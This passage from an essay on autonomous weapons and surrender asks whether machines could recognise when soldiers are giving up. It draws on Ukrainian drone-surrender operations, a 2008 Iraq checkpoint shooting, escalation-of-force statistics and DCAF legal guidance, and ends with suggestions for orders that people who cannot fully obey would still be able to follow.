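In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to drones and ground robots in an operation without infantry. A ground robot can wait beside a trench for longer than a small drone can hover over it, and it could carry a loudspeaker or a larger battery. But humans operate the drones in the surrender project, so its results support the procedure but don't show that software can recognise surrender by itself. An autonomous weapon would have to give clear instructions,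 follow the same man among several others and notice when he was trying to obey but could not.

### People who cannot comply

A wounded man may be unable to stand up, and a deaf man will not hear a loudspeaker. Someone who doesn't know the language may walk towards a voice telling him to stop. In September 2008, an elderly driver with cataracts failed to see US soldiers waving at him on a road in north-western Iraq. When they fired warning shots, he tried to stop, but his brakes were poor, and the soldiers killed him. They had followed the steps in order, but each step required him to see well or brake quickly.

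Base rates matter here, as they did with the ambulances. Suppose 1,000 civilians and ten attackers approach a checkpoint, and 95 per cent of the civilians obey an order to stop but none of the attackers do. Then 50 of the 60 people who fail to stop are civilians. Civilians may have made up a much larger share in Iraq. A senior military intelligence source told Reuters that there were about 4,000 escalation-of-force incidents in 2005 and that fewer than 2 per cent turned out to involve a real threat, though Macdonald could not confirm the figures.

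DCAF's guidance for soldiers shows how easily failing to follow an instruction can become a reason to shoot. In one exercise, 40 soldiers put down their weapons and walk towards a trench, and at 50 metres 20 of them start to run. DCAF acknowledges that they may be running from their own side's fire, and that it matters whether anyone told them not to run, but concludes that soldiers may attack the runners if the context suggests a trick. Soldiers in the trench would have only seconds to decide. An unmanned outpost with nobody behind it to protect could let the runners arrive and see whether they were surrendering.

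The law also limits what captors may demand. DCAF argues that a surrendering soldier must obey reasonable orders, such as kneeling or keeping still, but that captors cannot order him into danger and treat his refusal as a hostile act. If a drone ordered a man to cross a minefield, his refusal would not show whether his surrender was sincere.

Instructions are therefore safer if obeying them can increase trust but failing to obey them leads only to another check, unless the person does something hostile. A machine could repeat an order in several languages, use lights and gestures as well as sound, and watch for any attempt to respond. It could also give orders that are easier to obey. A man with a broken leg may be unable to come forward with raised hands, but he can stay where he is and keep away from his rifle. A faker can do that too, but while he does he is not attacking anyone, and the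 machine has more time to find out who he is.
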